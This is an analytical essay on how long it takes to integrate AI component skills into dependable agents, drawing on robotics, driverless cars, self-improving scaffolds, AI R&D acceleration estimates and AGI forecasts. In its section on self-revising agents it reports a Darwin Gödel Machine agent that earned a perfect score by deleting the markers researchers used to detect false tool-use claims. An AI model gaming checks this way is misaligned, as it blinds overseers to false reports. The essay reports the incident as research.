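Robots that handle objects went through a similar change in much less time. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to choose from a fixed set of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". The language model scored how useful each skill would be, and a second model scored how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two scores and picked the skill with the highest result.

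For example, someone tells the robot about a spilled drink when no sponge is in sight. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The second model gives them 0.05 and 0.9, because no sponge is within reach. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of requests and completed 74%. It could not do anything outside its set of skills, and the language model could not adjust a slipping grip.

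A vision-language-action model produces a robot's movements itself instead of choosing them from a menu. Developers train it on images, text and recorded robot movements together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the benefit they want. A robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should also pick up blue ones without new training examples.

The company Physical Intelligence released one such system, π0.7, in April 2026. The paper *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) connected to an "action expert" with 860 million. The system receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt, and it produces a short burst of movement. A separate planner breaks a request like "clean the kitchen" into steps like "open the fridge door". Another model generates an image of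 how the scene should look after the step, because words don't specify how to grip the handle.

Joint training hasn't eliminated the modules. Ai and colleagues, for example, block part of the training signal so that learning to move doesn't disturb the vision-language model. The parts learn to work together, but some of what one part learns can't change the others.

Physical Intelligence used two jobs to test whether π0.7 could recombine its skills. One was folding laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the robot succeeded as often as expert human operators did when they first controlled the same arms remotely. These operators had an average of 375 hours of practice, mostly on other robots.

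The other task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used the coaching to train the planner, and the robot improved without any new demonstrations of the movements. The robot could evidently make most of the movements already but lacked a way to put them in order. This supports the view that integration can be a short step, though the company chose the example and the videos don't measure how often the robot succeeds.

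### How robots perform with unfamiliar objects

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared a model called VLAct with a model trained without VLAct's extra stage of training, using real robots and ten attempts at each task. On short tasks of a familiar kind, VLAct succeeded 92.5% of the time and the other model 77.5%. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. In the hardest version, researchers replaced every object with a kind the robot had not trained on, such as a toy chicken or a pepper.

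The longer tasks gave partial credit, so 82.5% overstates how often the robot finished a task. For example, clearing the table had three steps, each worth a third of the marks. If each step succeeded independently 82.5% of the time, the robot would finish all three 56% of the time. By the same calculation, the weaker model would finish all three 11% of the time. Ten attempts per task is also a small sample.

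New tasks are much harder for robots than new objects. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on simulated tasks. The model's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% on tasks from its training and averaged 24% on unseen tasks. Even training on the exact task doesn't guarantee success. *LM-X* (2026) reports results for seven tasks on four types of real robot, with 20 attempts at each. All the models had trained on each task beforehand, and the best succeeded 73.5% of the time.

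Some of these failures occur where a robot's language processing connects to its movement. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot on six different instructions with the same four objects in front of it, so only the wording identified the task. The robot made the same motion every time and never succeeded. Its vision-language model had processed the instruction, but the part that produced movement had learned not to use the result. After researchers changed how the two were connected, the robot succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with new wording.

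Robot models that follow instructions can depend too closely on the exact wording. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate of the π0.5 model on a two-armed robot by 63.6% on average. ACT, an older model, was hardly affected, probably because it ignored instructions.

### Giving the robot outside tools

The competing approach keeps the skills apart and lets a general model call them as needed. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that planning a job and controlling a hand are too different for one model to learn reliably. They collected more than 100 tools for perception, memory, planning and movement, then tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, on clearing a desk, using a balance scale and copying a block structure.

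Every model failed all ten attempts at every task without tools, but each succeeded between four and nine times out of ten with them. Nobody had trained these models to move a robot arm, so they had little chance without tools, and the result is less dramatic than it looks.

The simulated tests are more informative about which skills can be separated. Tools raised success by 36 percentage points in navigation and 31 in household planning, but by only 7 in handling objects. A planner can use a message that the cup is behind the toaster, but it is much harder to describe how a cup is starting to slip, and the cup may fall before the reply arrives. Tools also roughly doubled one model's time per object-handling task, from 50 to 100 seconds.

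Tools also introduced a new source of error. The models nearly always wrote valid tool requests, but they often failed to act on the answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote valid requests 96% of the time and then chose the right action 4% of the time. GPT-5 did far better but still succeeded at both stages only 70% of the time. Newer models may well have improved.

On this evidence, developers can separate planning from the rest of the system more easily than they can separate movement. π0.7 is built roughly this way, with a separate planner and a single system trained jointly to see and move.

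### Why physical systems took so long

Of the causes of delay, only interfaces and rare combinations of events come from integration. Uber's discarded tracks and the robot that ignored its instructions were interface failures. Engineers can often repair such failures quickly once they find them, but finding them takes time because each module may pass its own tests.

Rare combinations of conditions take longer to encounter. Suppose there are 20 unusual conditions, such as a dark traffic light or a fire hose across the road, and each independently occurs on one trip in 1,000. They form 190 pairs, and any particular pair occurs on one trip in a million. A test fleet making 1,000 trips a week would encounter that pair about once every 19 years, while a service giving 500,000 rides a week would encounter it about every two weeks.

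In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck the pedestrian. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, which is the right response to most minor collisions but in this case dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

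During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of intersections with dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops. The cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that this was right, and so many requests arrived at once that they piled up and cars blocked intersections while they waited. Both the driving rule and the remote help had worked well when only a few lights were out.

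Other causes would have delayed these systems even if the parts had worked together perfectly.

Scarce data is the main obstacle for robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model on over 100,000 hours of real-world movement. The model succeeded at 57.4% of tasks in RoboCasa365, a simulated household test, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Waymo has driven more than 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be more than 15 million hours of driving, while Xiaomi's data had to cover many kinds of task.

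Hardware also limits what robots can do. Physical Intelligence's comparison of its AI system with human operators is useful because both used the same heavy arms and imprecise grippers. If skilled people also drop a shirt when using this equipment, better integration may not help much.

Even when a driverless car is safe, proving it takes time. American drivers have roughly 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. The chance of no deaths at the human rate is *e*^(−rate × miles), which falls to 5% after about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 4,000 cars would need under four months. The fleet would arguably have to start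 again after a major software update.

Regulation and money mostly affect how widely a working driverless car is used, so they belong to the adoption lag. Hubbard notes that California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Hong's (2026) Fortune article, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

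The years can't be divided neatly among these causes, partly because the same test miles both uncover rare combinations and prove safety. But Waymo grew from 10 markets in March 2026 to 15 by October, which suggests that most of the integration work from its first cities carried over to new ones.

### How far the lesson carries to office agents

Agents that work only on computers avoid several of these delays. They need no new hardware, and a failed practice run on a copy of the accounting software costs little and hurts nobody. Developers can also put a million different rare combinations into test invoices instead of waiting for them to occur. Driving companies create rare combinations in simulators, but those simulators have to imitate sensors, weather and other drivers, while an office agent can practice on the real program.

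Once an agent works, a company can add copies of software much faster than it can add driverless cars. Claims Journal cites a report that Waymo plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, an increase of 16,000. A software company with enough computing power could start that many more agents in a day.

Showing that an invoice agent is reliable also costs less than showing that a driverless car is safe. Suppose a company will let an agent approve payments unsupervised if the agent makes a serious error in no more than one batch in 10,000. By the same calculation as for cars, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 test batches without a serious error. At $2 a batch, the tests would cost $60,000, and many copies of the agent could run them at once. A five-year lag like the one before Waymo's first public service would therefore be surprising for invoices.

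The comparison with driverless cars is less reassuring for broader work, because a car has a single task and everyone can agree on whether it arrived without hitting anything. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, and that goals change along the way. Making 30,000 test cases for such work would be much harder, because someone would first have to decide what counts as an error.

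Copying a model also copies its errors. If 16,000 agents share a model that misreads a supplier's new invoice format, they may all pay the wrong amount on the same morning. Waymo's cars had a mild version of this problem during the power cut, when they all sent requests for help at once.

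## Can AI do its own integration work?

Architects, toolmakers and power companies had to redesign factories around electric motors, each on their own schedule, and the change took decades. A language model, by contrast, can write the program that connects it to an accounting portal, build a practice copy of the portal, run tests and fix what fails. If AI can do its own integration work like this, the time factories needed is a poor guide to how long agents will take.

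Much of the work of turning good component skills into a dependable agent is writing software and running experiments, which AI already does well. Each improvement in AI should therefore shorten the work that remains. Kokotajlo used a version of this argument in the 2023 debate about schlep.

Cheaper complements would also weaken the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. In the invented example of the motor maker, an industry that redesigned its machines when no other industry did spent $6 million to gain $3 million, so every industry waited. If AI cut the cost of a redesign to $2 million, each industry could profit by going first.

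The strength of the argument depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose a developer is building an agent for the company with the invoices in sequential steps, and AI makes the software steps ten times faster.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the agent to email, spreadsheets and the portal | 4 | 0.4 |
| Building test invoices and a program to grade the results | 6 | 0.6 |
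| Getting access to real accounts and agreeing who pays for errors | 5 | 5 |
| Trying the agent on three real month-ends | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

The project takes half as long, even though more than half of the work goes ten times faster. If AI did the software steps instantly, the project would still take eight months. AI can draft a liability agreement in a minute, but the bank, the insurer and the company have to accept it, and any step that needs three month-ends takes three months.

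Some of these slow steps belong to the adoption lag, because a working agent could exist before anyone settled who was liable for it. Limited access could delay the agent itself, because a developer who can't try it on real accounts may not be able to find out whether it is dependable there. Testing is even more constrained for robots, since a physical trial takes as long as the movement itself.

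### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The most literal case of AI doing its own integration is an agent that edits its own scaffold. *The Agency Overhang* raised this possibility in 2023 and noted that it would need little computing power, because the model itself stays the same. People were already trying it with AutoGPT. The post predicted that these attempts would achieve little, since language models were then far worse programmers than people.

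Two years later the models were good enough. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent and let it modify its own code. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, used a model to analyze that agent's failures and propose a change, and tested the changed agent on programming tasks. It archived agents that still worked, even mediocre ones, because a later change might build on them.

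After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on a set of SWE-bench tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. The gains also held when the researchers put a different model into the finished scaffold, and they carried over from Python to other programming languages.

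*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to develop a scaffold on one set of software repair tasks. When run with the larger GPT-5 on a related set, the scaffold matched the best human-designed ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) also let its system rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes, and applied the system to tasks outside programming, such as reviewing papers and grading mathematical solutions. Some of the system's additions, such as a lasting memory and a record of its own performance, helped in fields other than those where it had developed them.

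This is better evidence of transfer than the scaffolds that people build by hand for specific benchmarks, though each of these systems needed a score to improve against. An agent can also raise its score by cheating. When the Darwin Gödel Machine was given the task of stopping its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

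The early self-revising agents' gains also came from a low starting point. Later models did better on similar tasks with a scaffold of about 100 lines, so a strong model doesn't need most of what those agents invented. Automating scaffold design speeds up a part of integration that had already become fairly quick, at least in programming.

Companies now let agents improve working agent software too. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes an 11-hour run in which Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended on the software Google offers for building agents. One of the two accepted changes cut the overhead of preparing long sessions in memory by about 40%, and the other cut cold-start loading time by 21%. These changes make agents run faster, but there is no sign that they help agents finish more jobs.

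### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies should feel the effect first, because their engineers can use a new agent as soon as it works. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

In July, METR (2026) estimated that eight times as much code would yield about 2.83 times as much research if researchers used to spend half their time coding. It used a standard economic formula in which, under that condition, total output grows with the square root of the amount of code. The formula assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may overstate AI's effect. But it also assumes that AI helps only with code, which probably understates the effect.

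Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

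The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The faster trend is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

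METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

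Faster research doesn't necessarily shorten the integration lag. Suppose the component skills for a job would be ready in four years, and a dependable agent three years after that. If AI doubles the pace of work on the components but not on integration, the agent arrives in five years instead of seven, but the lag is still three years. If AI doubles the pace of both, the agent arrives in three and a half years and the lag is halved. The index at Anthropic mostly measures progress on tasks with clear answers, so it can't distinguish these cases.

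### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

Researchers at Anthropic may be getting far more than twice as much done as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power accounts for 40% of the usual rate of progress and better methods for 60%, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double.

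Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, making methods improve 2.7 times as fast through labor alone takes about 2.7², or seven, times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra roughly estimates the speed-up in labor at tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

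Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring nine colleagues would not have the same effect, because ten people get in one another's way. The estimate agrees with the staff's own impression, but this is weak evidence because METR has found that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for likely growth in research compute. When researchers get through more ideas, a company gains more from buying computing power to test them, so it probably buys more. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labor alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles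 it.

This is partly a dispute about how to divide credit for the speed-up between AI and the extra compute, because the compute was worth buying only if AI had made the researchers more productive. The division matters for forecasting because a company that couldn't get more chips would see a smaller speed-up from the same AI.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute must hold research back, since progress has already roughly doubled. A shortage could still slow research later. Davidson also notes that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, as happened with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

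### The difficulty of a controlled experiment

A randomized experiment could avoid some of these arguments about causes, but programmers have become reluctant to take part in one. After the trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR again decided at random whether a programmer could use AI on each task.

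In a later trial, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. But between 30 and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to join. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR judged the results unreliable.

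METR's next design gave every participant AI and varied the model. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

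That is a large gain between two models, and because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back unpleasant tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. METR also counted only active human work, so calendar time could have fallen by less. The task suits AI unusually well, since anyone can measure whether the script runs faster.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

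Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress. But in an interview with the *Financial Times* on November 29, the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to upgrade themselves, a major factor in its recent gains, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

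Both accounts could be true if AI was making up for a slowdown in human research. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year, all from human work. The easy ideas have since run out, so people alone would now add 6 points, and AI adds the other 4. Because the index still rises by 10 points a year, the company can truthfully report no speed-up, even though its chief is also right to call AI a major factor.

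The October finding was about the rate of improvement up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why releases had come so quickly afterward. An AI that helps engineers tune and debug smaller versions of a model could shorten the time between releases without making the best model much better. Research practices could also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, though that is a short time for a large change.

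The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile, because it was the first of the four releases. Google's safety report on Argon reported no significant speed-up, whereas Kavukcuoglu later included the model in a run of releases that he said self-improvement had helped produce. Both could be true if AI contributed to Argon without raising the overall pace, but an executive promoting a product has reason to emphasize the more exciting account. The report's October finding probably deserves more weight, even if it is now out of date.

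Google's finding doesn't contradict METR's estimate either, because Anthropic may have gained more from AI than Google. But the finding makes it risky to apply a twofold speed-up to the whole industry, as does METR's lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers.

### Work with a score and work without one

METR's tests of Anthropic's strongest models suggest that people still do the integration in open-ended research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks by itself.

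Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer could check, according to METR (2026). METR based this largely on the model's performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the aim is to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents had done poorly on the speedrun not long before, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results "underwhelming" when METR compared what agents and people achieved for the money. Despite the improvement, METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

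METR found that at Anthropic, too, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". A likely reason for this limitation is that developers can't easily score work such as choosing a new research direction, an example from Newsroom America.

AI has therefore been shown to shorten the engineering part of integration, at least when the work is scored. It can write connections between programs, revise a scaffold and speed up a training script. It probably also reduces the time needed to build test environments, since Mechanize already uses AI for part of that job, but the time saved would be lost if the grader were easy to cheat.

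It is less certain that an agent can choose the right score to improve against. An agent could revise its own scaffold overnight using thousands of test invoices. If whoever made the tests forgot that suppliers sometimes send corrections, the agent would get no practice handling them, and its rising score would hide the problem. An agent that could notice the omission itself would take over much more of the integration work, but the self-revising systems have mostly improved against tests that people chose for them.

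No one has yet tested how AI affects access, liability, physical trials and agreement among people. Most of these obstacles are missing at Anthropic, which can give its own agents access to its own computers, so it would be a mistake to expect its researchers' twofold speed-up at a hospital or a bank.

To test directly whether a model can do its own integration work, researchers could give two teams the same model and an unfamiliar purchasing system. Engineers on one team would build the agent by hand, while the other team would let the model build its own connections, tests and scaffold. Both agents would then have to pass the same hidden trial on real purchases. Researchers would record how many days each team spent programming and how many it spent waiting for permission, for month-end or for someone to decide what counted as a mistake.

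## What each view implies for timelines and warning time

When a general agent arrives depends on when its last missing component is good enough and how much integration work remains after that. The three views differ mostly on how much work will remain. A simple model with illustrative figures shows how much this difference matters and why a long expected delay doesn't guarantee much warning.

### A model of the arrival date

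Suppose tool use is good enough today, planning will be in one year, screen reading in two and memory in four. Combining these skills takes six years of work. If nobody starts that work until every component is ready, the agent arrives in year 10:

arrival = date of the last component + integration lag = 4 + 6 = 10

Finishing planning sooner would not help, because developers would still be waiting for memory.

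While memory is still poor, developers can connect the agent to email and accounting software and build test invoices. Suppose they can do four of the six years of integration work this way and start today. They finish that part in year 4, just as memory becomes good enough, so the lag falls from six years to two and the agent arrives in year 6. Training a model on whole tasks increases the overlap further, because the model practices combining its skills while they are still improving.

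AI assistance can shorten the work too. Assume that every component is ready now, and that the six years' work starts at today's speed but goes twice as fast after one year, four times as fast after two, and so on. The work done by time *T*, in years at today's speed, is

∫₀ᵀ 2^*t* d*t* = (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

Setting this equal to 6 gives 2^*T* = 1 + 6 ln 2 ≈ 5.16, so *T* is about 2.4 years.

At the same rate of doubling, sixty years of work would take only 5.4 years. A tenfold error in estimating the work would therefore shift the arrival date by three years. If AI doubled the speed once and the speed then stayed constant, the same error would shift the date by 27 years. People who expect decades of integration and people who expect a few years may therefore disagree more about whether AI will keep speeding up the work than about how much work there is. METR estimated that Anthropic was making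 progress about twice as fast as before, which is one doubling and doesn't show that a second will follow.

Some of the work also can't go faster. If two of the six years are spent waiting for permissions and real month-ends, the other four years of work take 1.9 years with AI's help, and the total is 3.9 years instead of 2.4. If the waiting comes first, programming starts at four times today's speed, and the total is 2.8 years.

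### How a long wait can end suddenly

Suppose that only one invention is missing, and that researchers find it at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait is 1/0.5, or two years, but the chance that they find it within six months is 1 − *e*^(−0.5 × 0.5), or 22%. After three years without success, the average further wait is still two years and the chance of finding it in the next six months is still 22%, so outside observers would see no sign that the invention was getting closer.

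*An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (shash42, 2025) argues roughly that a breakthrough raises benchmark scores quickly, but the size of the rise reveals little about when the next breakthrough will come. The essay proposes counting the capabilities that are still missing. A high count gives some warning. Suppose researchers pursue all the missing capabilities at once, and each independently has a 22% chance of being achieved within six months. The chance of achieving all of them in that time is about 5% if two are missing and 1% if three are.

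Engineering progress that people can see gives more warning. For example, a project might have four consecutive stages, each taking six months on average and having a constant chance of ending at any moment. The whole project would take two years on average, but the chance of finishing soon would rise with each completed stage.

| Stages completed | Chance that the agent arrives within six months |
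|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 8% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three | 63% |

Acceleration shortens this warning time. Suppose everyone recognizes that a general agent is coming once half of the six years' integration work is done. At today's speed, that leaves three years. If the speed doubles every year, developers reach the halfway point after 1.6 years and finish about nine months later, too soon for a government that still needs a year to respond. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that in some economic models the automation of AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

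### What people outside the laboratories would notice

| View | Before a general agent arrives | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wait for complements | Agents become useful in one field at a time, after a lot of custom work in each | Years |
| Integration is a short step | Separate skills score well while whole jobs fail, until a release or two changes that | Months, or almost none |
| General ability comes as services | AI covers more kinds of work each year, and starts building new services itself | Years for most jobs, but possibly little for a single agent assembled from the services |

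The first two views are hard to tell apart in advance, because two years of mediocre agents could come early in a long delay or at the end of a short one. If an overhang exists, the clearest sign of it may be a product that successfully combines the separate skills.

Developers can also use agents internally before releasing them, which reduces everyone else's warning. Suppose a developer builds a model that handles unfamiliar office work impressively eight months before it builds a dependable general agent. If it releases each model immediately, the public gets eight months' notice. If it holds each model back for six months, the public sees the first model only two months before the company starts using the general agent internally. Customers still get eight months' notice before they can buy the agent, which may be enough for an employer planning next year's hiring but isn't much help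 to a government worried about what the company does with the agent before releasing it.

Recent gaps have been shorter than that. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its release on April 7, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But if research inside the company goes twice as fast as before, the public misses as much progress in six weeks as it used to miss in twelve.

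Outsiders may also be warned that something has happened without seeing the evidence they need to evaluate the warning, as with the redacted report on Anthropic's acceleration. METR could say when redactions affected its findings, and it adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a warning sign of this kind, a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses it when capabilities progress, or can be expected to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

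### What the forecasts of 2026 leave out

The best-known forecasts have different targets, and none has a separate term for the integration lag. In an interview with Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

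24matins reported in October that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI in 2028 or perhaps 2029 (*Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

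An agent could reliably reconcile invoices and book travel without coming close to passing that test, so a general agent could arrive before Hassabis's AGI. Legg's milestone is closer to a general agent, but an AI might handle typical tasks one at a time and still need supervision over a month of them. 24matins reports that Google DeepMind still has several technical limitations to solve, so Hassabis's date is partly a guess about when missing components will be ready.

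Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while AI company leaders were mostly only a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three would put AGI anywhere from 2028 to 2035, though a rule based on short forecasts may not work for longer ones.

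#### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates for milestones in AI research and has revised them repeatedly this year. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

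*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 16, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo, for example, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed, and that this gain doubled every five months. He expected an automated coder to correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

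By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected faster progress than they had before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

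METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then projected the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's employees reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations in their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but most depend on recent evidence from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

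The closest thing to an integration lag in this work is an adjustment Brendan Halstead made in August to his estimate of the time from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. To allow for "unknown serial bottlenecks", he gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for this period. He reasoned that real AI research has more steps and interacting stages than the model does. Eli Lifland separately delayed his dates to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible data shortage, according to the AI Futures Project. Halstead's allowance is very small compared with the delay for driverless cars, which took about five years to go from a solo ride on public streets to a public service.

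The allowance may still be right, because AI researchers can try their own agents without asking a regulator, and much of the work is software. But these dates shouldn't be applied to hospitals or purchasing departments. The group also forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so its dates exclude any deliberate slowdown.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gave a later date using eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The post's objection to the larger model was that one parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow at an accelerating rate, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project came to share some of this concern, writing in its August update that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond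 to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

#### Projecting time horizons

In simple projections of time horizons, the dates depend heavily on the standard one sets. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month in mid-2027 and one working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. If doubling slowed to its older pace of once every seven months, the horizon would not reach a working year until early 2030.

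A 50% success rate is too low for unattended work, however. If an agent's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, it needs a 50% horizon of about 3,960 hours to finish 40-hour tasks 99% of the time. Reaching that horizon takes another 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current pace. Even with no slowdown, a dependable agent for week-long jobs would therefore arrive in late 2028, and the 2026 measurement does not show that one already exists. The 2028 estimate is only as reliable as the assumed relationship between odds and task length.

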